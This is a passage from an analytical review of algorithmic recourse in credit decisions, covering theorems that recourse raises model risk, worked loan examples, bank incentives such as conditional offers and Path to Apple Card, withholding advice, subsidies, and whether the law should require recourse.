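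### Why stopping at the boundary causes mistakes

If wrongly accepting an applicant counts the same as wrongly refusing one, a model that makes the best possible decisions from the records it has accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying and refuses everyone else. An applicant exactly on the boundary therefore has a 50% chance of repaying.

For two refused applicants, the chance of a mistake changes like this:

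| Chance of repaying today | Mistake if refused | Mistake after recourse, compliant | Mistake after recourse, defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The model had a 90% chance of being right when it refused the second applicant. After recourse, it accepts them and has only a 50% chance of being right, even though they have improved a great deal.

If p is a refused applicant's original chance of repaying, recourse raises the chance of a mistake by ½ − p in the compliant case and by 1 − 2p in the defiant case. Both increases are positive because the model refuses only people whose p is below ½. Averaging over everyone who acts on a recommendation gives the paper's first theorem, that recourse never lowers the risk of an optimal model and raises it if any refused applicants act on it. The increase in the defiant case is twice that in the compliant case.

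The theorem holds for any cost function that puts the recommendation on the boundary, no matter which applicants choose to act. Applicants add little to the risk if they are just below the boundary and a lot if they are far below it.

#### An example with two features

Fokkema and colleagues work through an example in which half of all applicants would repay and half would default. Each applicant has two features. The repayers' values cluster around (1, 1) and the defaulters' around (−1, −1), forming two bell-shaped clouds that overlap. The best boundary is the straight line halfway between the two centers.

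Some people in each cloud lie on the wrong side of the line. The distance between the two centres, adjusted for the spread of the clouds, is about 2.31, and the share on the wrong side is

> Φ(−2.31 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.124

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The risk without recourse is therefore about 12.4%, which the paper rounds to 0.1.

Suppose every refused applicant, half the population, moves to the boundary. In the compliant case, half of them default, which contributes 25 percentage points of risk. The model had already accepted the other half of the population, and 12.4% of those people default, adding 6.2 points for a total of about 31%. In the defiant case, the model accepts everyone but nobody's chance of repaying has changed, so half of all decisions are wrong.

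These figures hold only if every refused applicant acts. If each is equally likely to act, the increase in risk is proportional to the share who do. If one in five acted, the risk in the compliant case would rise from 12.4% to about 16%.

#### Models that are less than perfect

No institution has an optimal model, so Fokkema and colleagues prove two further results. The first covers models whose boundary is slightly misplaced, so that people on it repay with a probability within ε of 50%. In the compliant case, recourse still raises the risk if at least a share ½ + ε of the refused people who act would have defaulted, which is 55% when ε is five percentage points. In the defiant case, the risk rises unless most of the refused people who act would have repaid, and then there would have been little reason to refuse them.

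The other result measures mistakes by the model's confidence instead of counting right and wrong decisions. Under log loss, a common measure of this kind, a prediction of 50% gets a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the outcome. Recourse raises the average penalty whenever the model's average penalty on the people who move was below ln 2 before they moved.

This makes log loss a poor guide to whether recourse helps. An applicant at the boundary adds the same loss whether they repay or default, so log loss is the same for a programme whose participants all repay as for one whose participants all default.

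### What happened in the experiments

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten models, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on three artificial datasets with two features each. They assumed the compliant case and repeated each test ten times. On two of the datasets, recourse raised the risk for every model. One neural network's error rate rose from 3% to 26%.

On the third, the qualified people formed a small circle inside a larger circle of unqualified people. Most models did somewhat worse with recourse, although the margins of error often overlapped. Logistic regression improved, and its error rate fell from 52% to 36%. It can only separate people with a straight line, and that line cut through both circles. Moving refused people to the line therefore put many of them inside the small circle of qualified people.

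They also used three real datasets, with the same ten models and three ways of finding recommendations, for 30 combinations on each:

| Dataset | Average risk rose | Unchanged to two decimals | Average risk fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Census income | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Credit | 2 | 15 | 13 |

This table counts averages, and some of the differences are smaller than their margins of error.

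#### Outcomes from another model

Real datasets don't show what would have happened to people if they had followed a recommendation. Fokkema and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on between 7,000 and 50,000 records from each dataset to estimate the probability of each outcome, and used those probabilities to draw outcomes after recourse. The experiments therefore assume that applicants who change their records have the same chances as people who already had those records, and can't test whether this is true.

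Some results also depend heavily on how well the two models agree. With naive Bayes, a simple model, and Wachter and colleagues' search method, the risk on the census data rose from 18% to 76%. If the model's boundary had been in the right place, only about half of the people who moved would have been unqualified. The favourable outcome in this data is earning over $50,000, and 76% of people don't earn that much. A risk of 76% is therefore what one would expect if the model accepted everyone and nobody had improved, even though the experiment assumed that people had.

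The opposite happened with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. With the same search method, its risk on the census data fell from 15% to 5%. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may come from models that are not much better than guessing about the people they refuse. That can't be the reason here, because the model's overall error rate means that at least 84% of the people it refused were unqualified. A more likely explanation is that its recommendations moved people to profiles where the separate model's estimate of their chances was far above 50%.

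#### The Credit data

The Credit data fit the theorem worst. Only about 7% of the people in this dataset default, so a lender could be right 93% of the time by accepting everybody. Several of the models were less accurate than that. Logistic regression, for example, was wrong 17% of the time without recourse and 5% with it. Fokkema and colleagues note that their theorems cover only accurate models, and that the estimates for this dataset vary too much to confirm that recourse helped.

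Logistic regression had a high error rate because its training gave the few defaulters as much total weight as the many repayers, which makes a model refuse people much more readily. At most 7% of its decisions could have been loans to defaulters, so it must have wrongly refused at least 10% of all applicants, a kind of mistake that cautious lenders make on purpose. Recourse reduced the model's mistakes by getting many of the wrongly refused applicants accepted.

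### Which mistakes recourse adds

The rise in risk from 12% to 31% combines wrongful refusals and wrongful loans, so it doesn't show how much the lender gains or loses. Fokkema and colleagues don't separate the two errors in this example, but their formulas can be used to do so. The table below is a new calculation, not one from their paper, for 1,000 applicants. It assumes that the lender gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses one from each default.

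| | No recourse | Compliant case | Defiant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and repay | 438 | 688 | 500 |
| Accepted, and default | 62 | 312 | 500 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 438 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | 12.4% | 31.2% | 50% |
| Lender's return | 376 | 376 | 0 |

In the compliant case, wrongful refusals fall from about 6% of the population to none, while wrongful acceptances rise from about 6% to 31%. The lender makes as much money as before, because the 500 people it newly accepts are as likely to repay as to default. In the defiant case, it loses its entire return.

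In the compliant case, the risk rises even though the lender is no poorer, because risk measures how far the lender's earnings fall short of what it would earn with perfect foresight. Without recourse, a lender with perfect foresight would lend to the 500 people who were going to repay and earn 500, which is 124 more than the real lender earned. After everyone improves, 688 people can repay, so the lender with perfect foresight would earn 688, and the shortfall grows to 312. The extra defaults can still do harm, but a higher risk doesn't by itself show that the lender has lost anything.

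Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, measure a lender's success as repaid loans minus defaults, like the last row of the table. They prove that this measure goes up, on average, when applicants make real improvements and down when they only misreport their features, provided that the people the model accepts are at least 50% likely to repay. At exactly 50%, the gain from an improvement is zero. This result is compatible with Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, which is about the lender's mistakes rather than its return. In the compliant case, mistakes can increase while the return holds steady or grows.

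#### Lenders that require better odds

A boundary at 50% makes sense only if both mistakes cost the same, which is rarely true of loans. A lender earns a little interest when a borrower repays, but can lose most of the money when one doesn't. According to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), American lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of at least 620 for their best ordinary loans. Among people with that score, 18% defaulted on at least one of their accounts, but the chance of default on a single new loan was about 2%.

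Suppose a lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying and refuses anyone below that. Refusing an applicant with a 60% chance is a mistake 60% of the time, because they would have repaid. If the applicant follows the recourse and raises their chance to 82%, accepting them is a mistake only 18% of the time. For this lender, compliant recourse increases the number of mistakes only if the people who act on it had, on average, less than an 18% chance of repaying beforehand.

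Fokkema and colleagues' argument applies again if mistakes are weighted by their cost. For this lender to break even at 82%, a default must cost it 82 units for every 18 it earns from a repaid loan. Refusing the applicant had an expected cost of 0.60 × 18 = 10.8 in lost earnings, while accepting them at the boundary has an expected cost of 0.18 × 82 ≈ 14.8. The weighted risk has gone up, but the lender's expected profit is zero either way, because a refusal earns nothing and a loan at the boundary breaks even.

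So the theorem still holds when the threshold changes, provided the measure of risk changes with it. But recourse is no longer like a coin toss, because a person who really improves enough to satisfy this lender will usually repay.

### What a default costs the applicant

The lender's return leaves out the person who has to live with the debt. For applicants, getting accepted is worthwhile if

> chance of repaying × benefit of the loan > chance of defaulting × harm of default + effort of following the recommendation

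Counting the benefit only for people who repay is a simplification, because someone who defaults on a car loan may have used the car to get to work for a year first.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) gives one way to put numbers on the harm. It assumes that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so borrowers need a two-thirds chance of repaying just to keep their score level on average. It also assumes that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank needs an 80% chance. These are the average effects on the scores of people who get a loan through recourse:

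| Applicant's real chance of repaying | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|
| 12.4% (refused people in the two-feature example, defiant case) | −122 |
| 50% (the same people, compliant case) | −37.5 |
| 80% (the bank's break-even point) | +30 |

With these numbers, recourse to a 50% boundary harms the average person who follows it, even if they really improve. This supports Fokkema and colleagues' conclusion, though their reason was the error rate. A bank that protects its own profits sets a higher boundary, where people who really improve gain on average. The higher boundary doesn't protect people who have only changed their record, because the bank can't see that their chance of repaying is still low.

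The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the answer depends on them. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), which uses similar credit data, includes a version in which scores fall only after a default and never rise, so every loan to someone who might default harms them in expectation. At the other extreme, Olckers and Walsh (2023) assume in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* that acceptance is worth the same to an applicant whether or not they repay. A default then does the applicant no harm, and the effort is the only drawback of following the advice. Neither assumption is plausible for most borrowers.

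#### Evidence from people near the cutoff

Recourse takes people to the point where a lender only just accepts them, so the best evidence on what happens after that would come from people already at that point. Two studies of such borrowers, both on expensive short-term loans in Britain, have conflicting findings.

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How do payday loans affect borrowers?*, matched records of 99% of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years to credit files. They compared people just above and just below a lender's cutoff, who are otherwise very similar. The loans briefly relieved a shortage of cash and led people to borrow more elsewhere. In the following months, the loans caused a lasting increase in defaults and pushed people over their overdraft limits.

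Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found a similar pattern for the average applicant to one high-cost lender. Taking the loan immediately and permanently lowered their credit score, and led to more defaults and more refusals by ordinary lenders. But it did not change the scores of marginal applicants, perhaps because their credit records were already poor when they applied.

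The two studies show that getting accepted can hurt people, and that the harm depends on what they had to lose. Someone who spends a year rebuilding a credit record before reapplying has more to lose from a default than when the lender first refused them. But neither study is about recourse. Payday loans cost far more than bank loans, and nobody had told these borrowers how to improve before they applied.

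### Aiming past the boundary

If the problem comes from stopping at the boundary, recommending a larger change should fix it, and in the compliant case it does. The next table shows this for the two-feature example, again with 1,000 applicants, assuming that everyone who was refused reaches the target. The extra effort is calculated by assuming that effort is proportional to straight-line distance.

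| Chance of repaying at the target | Defaults | Risk | Lender's return | Average extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 312 | 31.2% | 376 | none |
| 75% | 187 | 18.7% | 626 | 37% |
| 90% | 112 | 11.2% | 776 | 74% |

Recourse reduces the risk below its original 12.4% only if people at the target have at least about an 88% chance of repaying. But the lender can benefit even when the risk rises. If the chance is 75%, the model is wrong more often than it was without recourse, but the lender's return is two-thirds higher. Under the assumptions about credit scores above, people who reach this target also gain about 19 points on average. If we treated any increase in risk as harm, we would reject a policy that benefits both the lender and the borrowers.

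The larger change takes applicants 37% or 74% more effort on average, and in practice some would give up, including some who would have repaid anyway. Of the 500 people the model originally refuses in this example, 62 would have repaid without changing anything, and sending them further past the boundary makes them do more to get a loan they already deserved.

In the defiant case, a higher target doesn't help, because people's chances of repaying stay the same however much their records change. Raising the target can only reduce the number of people who reach it. An institution therefore needs to know whether its advice makes people better qualified before it can choose a sensible target.

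Fokkema and colleagues object that methods that move people further into the acceptance region select realistic or typical profiles without accounting for the chance that the person will qualify. If such a method avoids raising the risk, it does so "by luck, but not by design". This criticism is fair for the methods they discuss, since a profile can be very common among applicants and still belong to people who often default. It applies less well to improvement-focused recourse, which lets the institution choose the required chance of becoming qualified. They mention that approach only as a way of getting closer to the compliant case.

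More recent work makes the target explicit. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, let the user name the confidence they want, and search for the smallest change that reaches it:

> minimise d(x, z) over all z such that |s(z) − target| ≤ tolerance

An applicant could ask, for example, what it would take to reach 80% confidence, and a lender could use the formula to offer several targets with their costs. However, s(z) is the model's confidence, and an applicant who games the model can reach 90% confidence while having only a 10% chance of repaying. The experiments test how stable the recommendations are and don't follow anyone who acted on one.

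### Does recourse have to work nearly every time?

Fokkema and colleagues anticipate the objection that recourse is sometimes beneficial, and reply that it would have to be beneficial nearly all the time to be suitable for broad adoption.

This standard is reasonable for a rule that would make every institution give standard recourse to everyone it refuses, because the rule would cover lenders that don't know what causes people to repay and whose software recommends only enough change to reach the decision boundary. The standard is too strict for an institution that can tell in advance when its advice is likely to help. Doctors prescribe a medicine to the patients it suits, even if it would harm most people who took it at random. Similarly, a bank can recommend paying off debt to people whose budgets allow it, require applicants to clear the boundary by a margin, and check whether the first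 few hundred borrowers repay.

The proof assumes that refused applicants who get no recourse stay exactly as they are. Fokkema and colleagues say that any gaming that happens without recourse is already part of the original data, so the theorem isolates what recourse adds. But a real applicant who receives only a reason code may still try to change something, and may choose a worse change than the one a recommendation would have suggested. If applicants are going to act anyway, the relevant comparison is between defaults after good advice and defaults after guesswork, which the theorem doesn't address.

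Fokkema and colleagues suggest contestation as an alternative. In the two-feature example, an appeals process that found every wrongful refusal would get 62 more people accepted, all of whom would repay. The risk would fall from 12.4% to 6.2%, and the lender's return would rise from 376 to 438. This is better than recourse for those 62 people, who get the loan without having to change. But the model in the example already makes the best use of its records, so reviewers could find these people only by using information missing from the records. An appeal also wouldn't help the other 438 people, who would default as things stand, whereas recourse makes many of them able to repay in the compliant case.

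Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the effort of following recommendations, and that including it would make recourse look worse. They also note that applicants and institutions may care about different outcomes, which could change their conclusions. This second limitation matters more, because a single error rate gives equal weight to a wrongful refusal and a default for everyone, and hardly anyone affected would see them as equally bad.

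Later research has mostly measured other things instead of disputing the proof. König and colleagues describe it as a result about accuracy from the modeller's point of view, and ask instead whether the advice stays valid after the model is refitted. Advice can stay valid even when recourse makes decisions less accurate. In the compliant case, people who move to a new record repay as often as those who already had it, so a refitted model still accepts them, but the error rate rises from 12% to 31%.

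*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) is more favourable to recourse. In its model, applicants and institutions adapt their behaviour over time, and strict institutions both offer recourse and try to detect cheating. Recourse can then lead applicants to improve instead of cheating, and leave everyone relatively well off. Detection matters because it gives applicants a reason to make the recommended change and not just appear to. An institution that can't tell real changes from faked ones can instead raise its threshold in anticipation of the applicants its advice will bring back.

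## What institutions gain by offering, withholding or requiring recourse

A bank that expects refused applicants to return with better records can raise its threshold, attach conditions to loans it would otherwise have made without them, or withhold its advice. Most research on recourse leaves out these responses and assumes that the institution only sets a rule, refuses some people and then advises them.

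### Raising the threshold in advance

Fokkema and colleagues' accuracy theorem assumes a fixed model, but they also consider a bank that chooses its model knowing it will have to offer recourse. In the worked loan example, the bank lends to anyone who scores 4 or more. If refused applicants follow its advice only when they are at most one point short, the bank can raise its threshold to 5. Applicants who score between 4 and 5 then make the recommended change and get the loan, while those below 4 don't try. The bank lends to the same people as before, but some of them have to do extra work first.

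Two theorems show what the bank gets out of this. Both assume that it can always find a new rule that cancels out the effect of recourse, as it can by shifting a straight boundary. In the defiant case, where applicants change only their records, the lowest error rate the bank can reach is exactly what it was without recourse. In the compliant case, where they really improve,

> lowest risk with recourse ≤ lowest risk without recourse − Δ

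where Δ is the drop in errors from lending to the same people after they have improved. Fewer errors are likely but not certain, because Δ depends on how the improvement changes people's chances.

The table applies this to the earlier two-feature example with 1,000 applicants. The bank moves its boundary to the line where 75% of people repay. Everyone between the old and new lines makes the change, and nobody further back does. The figures are a new calculation from the paper's assumptions.

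| | No recourse | Higher threshold, real improvement | Higher threshold, no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Had to make a change first | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Accepted, and default | 62 | 50 | 62 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Risk | 12.4% | 11.2% | 12.4% |

Nobody the bank originally refused gains anything in either version. The 99 people who have to do the work would have got the loan anyway, and nearly two-thirds of them would have repaid it without changing. Their effort achieves nothing unless the improvement is real, in which case it prevents about 12 defaults and so benefits the borrowers as well as the bank.

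The bank doesn't have to keep its old decisions. When the improvement is real, a threshold slightly below the new one would reduce its errors a little further and accept a few people it used to refuse. The strategy also depends on predicting who will act. If a third of the 99 can't make the change, 33 people lose a loan they would have received if the bank had never offered recourse.

### Conditional offers

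In the September 2026 version of their paper, Olckers and Walsh let the bank decide whether to offer recourse at all. The bank sees a score that gives the chance p that an applicant is profitable. It can accept, refuse, or make a conditional offer, which promises acceptance to anyone who completes a requirement of size r. Their numerical example works like this:

- A profitable applicant earns the bank 1, and an unprofitable one costs it 1.5.
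- Acceptance is worth 5 to every applicant.
- The bank can set r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.8. Completing the requirement costs a profitable applicant r and an unprofitable one 1.2r, plus a random personal cost between 0 and 10.
- Each completed requirement adds 0.15r to the bank's profit.

Without recourse, the bank accepts everyone with p of at least 0.60, its break-even point. With recourse, it refuses people with p below 0.362, makes conditional offers to those between 0.362 and 0.661, and accepts the rest outright.

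Applicants complete the requirement only if it costs them no more than acceptance is worth, so

> chance of completing = p × (5 − r) ÷ 10 + (1 − p) × (5 − 1.2r) ÷ 10

At the lower end of the range, the bank asks for the maximum of 2.8, and the chance is 0.362 × 0.22 + 0.638 × 0.164, or about 18%. The table gives the same calculation for other applicants. The last two columns show each applicant's expected gain after subtracting the cost of the requirement.

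| Chance of being profitable | Requirement | Chance of completing | Expected benefit without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.362 | 2.80 | 18% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 2.69 | 21% | 5 | 0.22 |
| Just under 0.661 | 2.18 | 27% | 5 | 0.36 |

People below 0.60 gain a small chance of a loan the bank would otherwise have refused them. People from 0.60 up to 0.661 lose the certainty of a loan, and about three-quarters of them don't get one. If applicants were spread evenly within each group, the first group would have to be roughly 25 times as large as the second for the total gains to match the total losses.

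The bank gains very little from this trade. For an applicant at 0.65, its expected profit rises from 0.125 to 0.146, while the applicant's expected benefit falls from 5 to 0.33.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Because the random personal cost can reach 10, half of all applicants would give up even if the requirement itself cost them nothing. If more people could complete the requirement, those above 0.60 would lose less. But under Olckers and Walsh's general assumptions, people above the bank's old cutoff are worse off whenever it makes conditional offers on both sides of that cutoff.

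Two features of the model make this harm more likely than it would be in practice. First, the bank has to stick to its threat to refuse people who don't complete the requirement. It would still make an expected profit of about 0.09 by accepting an applicant at 0.65 who had given up, so a real bank might relent. Second, the model has only one bank. In practice, an applicant at 0.65 could go to a competitor that still accepts people outright, and the first bank might not add conditions for fear of losing good customers. Olckers and Walsh leave the effect of competition open.

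#### Why better recourse can bring stricter terms

When recourse becomes more productive, meaning that each completed requirement adds more to the bank's profit, the bank keeps the extra profit. Applicants don't necessarily benefit, because the change affects them only through the offers the bank makes.

If the bank's gain rises from 0.15r to 0.20r, then by the same formulas conditional offers run from about 0.310 to 0.677, instead of 0.362 to 0.661. Some people who would have been rejected now get a conditional offer, and so do some who would have been accepted outright.

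The bank may also change the terms for people who already had an offer. A stricter requirement earns more from each person who completes it but makes more people give up. The bank doesn't want to put off promising applicants, so it asks a lot of them mainly because a completed requirement is valuable, and it asks for more when that value rises. With less promising applicants, it sets a strict requirement partly to discourage the unprofitable ones. When each completion is worth more, the bank loses more by driving people away, so it relaxes the terms for this group.

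In the example, the switch comes at p = 0.643. At 0.65, the requirement rises only from 2.27 to 2.29, so applicants have much more reason to worry about losing outright acceptance than about the stricter terms.

### Path to Apple Card

Goldman Sachs, which issues Apple's credit card, offers rejected applicants something close to algorithmic recourse through a programme called Path to Apple Card. The programme was optional and could run for four months when it began in June 2020, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants Get Approved* (2020).

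Not everyone gets an invitation. According to Apple, Goldman Sachs invites people if it determines that they could meet its requirements after completing personalised steps, such as:

- making all required payments on time
- reducing credit card and personal loan debt to a personal target
- dealing with balances that are past due.

A bankruptcy, a repossession or a new debt in collections ends participation. Olckers and Walsh quote an applicant who had to pay off an old card in collections and cut their card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Cutting the card debt alone meant paying more than $830 a month, a lot for someone who has just failed a credit check, although it also saves them interest whether or not they get the card.

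People who finish the programme have 14 days to reapply. After that, Goldman Sachs may judge them by its standard criteria instead of the programme's requirements. Approval may also depend on whether their income has fallen or their monthly payments have risen. The offer resembles a time-limited guarantee but is not a firm promise, and the applicant bears the risk of bad luck.

Apple (2024) reported that more than 200,000 people had completed the steps and been approved, which shows that a lender can run such a programme at scale. The figure doesn't show how well the programme works, because Apple did not report how many people enrolled, how many dropped out, or how many of those approved later defaulted.

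An earlier count suggests how much the missing enrolment figure could matter. DP Tribune's article *New York's Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn't violate fair lending laws* put enrolment at more than 70,000 and approvals at nearly 5,000 about nine months after the launch, an approval rate of roughly 7%. Many of the others may still have been working through their steps. But if 7% were the long-run rate, 200,000 approvals would mean about 2.8 million enrolments, compared with 400,000 if half of those who enrolled succeeded. The programme would waste far more of people's effort in the first case.

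Some people might also have qualified by paying down their debts without the programme, and a randomised trial could have shown how many.

The missing default figures matter too, since new accounts carried interest rates of 17.74% to 27.99% in October 2026. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Apple Card's delinquency rate is 4%, against an industry average of 3.05%, and that 34% of its lending is subprime. These figures cover all cardholders, so they can't show whether people who came through the programme did better or worse than other cardholders.

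The selective invitations fit Olckers and Walsh's prediction that a bank will leave out the least promising applicants. Their more worrying prediction, that a bank will reject some people it would have accepted if it didn't offer recourse, is much harder to check. An applicant whom Goldman Sachs rejected for this reason would see only a refusal and an invitation. Comparing approval rates before and after the launch wouldn't settle the question either, because the programme began during the pandemic, when lenders had other reasons to change their standards.

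Goldman Sachs (2026) announced in January that it had agreed to transfer the card to Chase. Apple expects the transition to take about two years from then and is still accepting applications. It still directs refused applicants to the programme if they have an invitation, but its information about the move doesn't mention whether Chase will keep the programme.

### Advice that other applicants can copy

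Applicants share information, which gives a bank another reason to withhold recourse. Chen and colleagues point to websites such as GradCafe, where people applying to graduate school can see other applicants' records. If a bank tells one person exactly what record would get them accepted, others may claim to have that record too.

In their model, a refused applicant can make the recommended change, or misreport their features to match someone else's successful or recommended record. They choose whichever costs less, and do nothing if both cost more than acceptance is worth. Recommended records are especially tempting to copy because they are close to the decision boundary, so matching one usually takes less misreporting.

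In an invented example, a bank earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. It tells an applicant how to reach a record with which 70% of people repay, and expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if the applicant does so. Two other people, each with a 30% chance of repaying, then copy the record without becoming more likely to repay. The bank expects to lose 0.4 on each of their loans, so giving the advice leaves it with an expected net loss of 0.4.

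A bank in this position would advise only some of the people it refuses. Finding the best group to advise is computationally hard, but Chen and colleagues argue that the bank could use a standard approximation.

They tested the model on records of law students, census data on income and German credit records. In each of 100 runs, they assigned random costs to changing and misreporting each feature, and gave each successful or recommended record a 70% chance of becoming public. As the bank advised a larger share of refused applicants, the share who made real changes generally fell and the share who misreported rose.

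This result depends on the bank being unable to tell true records from false ones. No real applicants took part, and the random costs let some simulated applicants lie with little effort about things a bank can easily check. For example, a bank can check whether a borrower has paid off a credit card, because the balance appears in a credit report.

The main steps in Path to Apple Card concern debts and payments, which Goldman Sachs can follow through monthly credit reviews. None of the steps Apple describes requires a higher income, which Apple lists among the facts applicants report themselves. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that banks may limit recourse to features they can verify. A simpler possible explanation is that few people can get a substantial raise in four months.

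#### Who pays when the bank keeps quiet

Withholding advice protects the bank from people who lie, but it makes it harder for those who would really improve to be accepted. In the worked loan example, an applicant with a score of 2 can be accepted by repaying $6,667. Suppose the bank won't tell them this, and the nearest successful record they can find online has a score of 5. They would have to repay $10,000 to match that score by reducing debt alone, which takes 6 units of effort instead of 4. Chen and colleagues call the extra 2 units the social cost of withholding recourse.

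They also compared this cost, and the share of people making real changes, between white and non-white law students, men and women in the census data, and younger and older people in the credit data. They found gaps and concluded that withholding tends to burden disadvantaged groups more. Losing the shortest route hurts people more if they start further from acceptance or find it harder to change.

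### Subsidies

Instead of making lies more expensive through fines or audits, a government could make real changes cheaper. Chen and colleagues study a subsidy that pays a share α of everyone's cost:

> cost to the applicant = (1 − α) × full cost of the change

They prove that, for a given set of public records, a larger subsidy never reduces the share of people who make real changes. Under further assumptions about costs, it also raises the bank's profit. In the experiments, as the subsidy approached the full cost, almost everyone chose to improve and misreporting almost disappeared.

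A small subsidy can make inequality worse, however. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, the necessary change costs 1.2 in group A and 2 in group B, and nobody can lie. These are the costs after a subsidy:

| Subsidy | Group A | Group B | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2 | Nobody |
| 25% | 0.9 | 1.5 | Group A only |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.8 | Both groups |

In the experiments, too, strong subsidies greatly reduced the gaps between groups, but weaker ones sometimes widened the gap in who made real changes, because only people whose costs were already low could use them. A government with a small budget might therefore do better to offer a large subsidy to the people with the highest costs than a small one to everyone.

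Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies to fines partly because subsidies don't require anyone to check who is telling the truth, so no honest person gets fined by mistake. This is true of free classes on managing money, one of their examples, but less true of cash, because a government that helped people pay off their debts would have to check that the debts existed and that the money went to the lender.

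They leave open how to weigh the expense against the benefits. A subsidy also helps only if the change it pays for helps. The credit-builder trial in St. Louis made a recommended step easier to take, much as a subsidy would, and found no average effect on credit scores.

### Whether the law should require recourse

If recourse should be open to everyone, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue, the obvious next step is to make it a legal duty, but existing laws generally don't impose one. One strong argument for a duty is that institutions left to themselves will advise only the people they profit from advising. In Olckers and Walsh's model, the bank offers recourse to everyone it would otherwise refuse only if it can set a requirement that makes even unprofitable applicants worth accepting, or one that no unprofitable applicant will complete. In their example, the bank can do neither, so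 someone with a 30% chance of being profitable gets no offer, however willing they are to work for it.

But a bank could easily satisfy a legal duty to make an offer by making one that few applicants would complete. Suppose the bank in the example could set a requirement of 4.2, well above the usual maximum of 2.8. No unprofitable applicant would complete it, and only 8% of profitable ones would. The bank could profitably make this offer to everyone, including the applicant at 30%, who would have a 2.4% chance of completing it.

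Regulators could limit how demanding the offers are. Olckers and Walsh raise this possibility but do not analyse it. The next table uses their parameters to show how a duty to make an offer would affect the same applicant, first with the strictest requirement in the example and then with a limit of 1.

| | Requirement of 2.8 | Requirement of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing | 18% | 39% |
| Applicant's expected benefit | 0.17 | 0.75 |
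| Bank's expected loss | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Share of those completing who are unprofitable | 63% | 69% |

The limit makes the offer worth more than four times as much to the applicant and costs the bank about seven times as much. The bank may pass this cost on to its customers through higher interest rates or a stricter threshold. The applicant's gain is less certain than it looks, because the model leaves out the harm of a default. Most people who completed either requirement would be unprofitable for the bank, and if that is because they default, some would have been better off without the loan.

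A mandate could also encourage the strategies described earlier. A bank that has to advise everyone may raise its threshold first, so that its advice brings back only the people it wanted anyway. If the bank can't verify what applicants report, compulsory advice may lead many of them to submit copied records in the next round, and raising the threshold would then be reasonable. In both cases, those harmed include applicants who would have been accepted before the law changed. A count of how many refused people receive recourse leaves them out, so they are easy to overlook.

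Requiring private lenders to publish the results of their recourse programmes looks like a better first step than requiring them to offer recourse to everyone. Lenders could report how many people they accept outright, how many they invite into the programme, how many complete the steps and how many later default, with separate figures for legally protected groups. If outright acceptances fell after a programme began, a regulator would have a reason to look at individual files, though the fall would not prove that the lender had started attaching conditions to loans it used to make without them.

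The case for requiring recourse is stronger when the institution can't choose its own threshold. If the law sets the conditions for a disability benefit or a residence permit, the agency can't tighten them when it expects more people to qualify. It doesn't select applicants for profit, and they usually can't go elsewhere. Refused applicants shouldn't have to guess at conditions that the law already sets. Telling them which condition they failed, and what evidence or change would satisfy it, could help some of them lie, but the agency can check documents.
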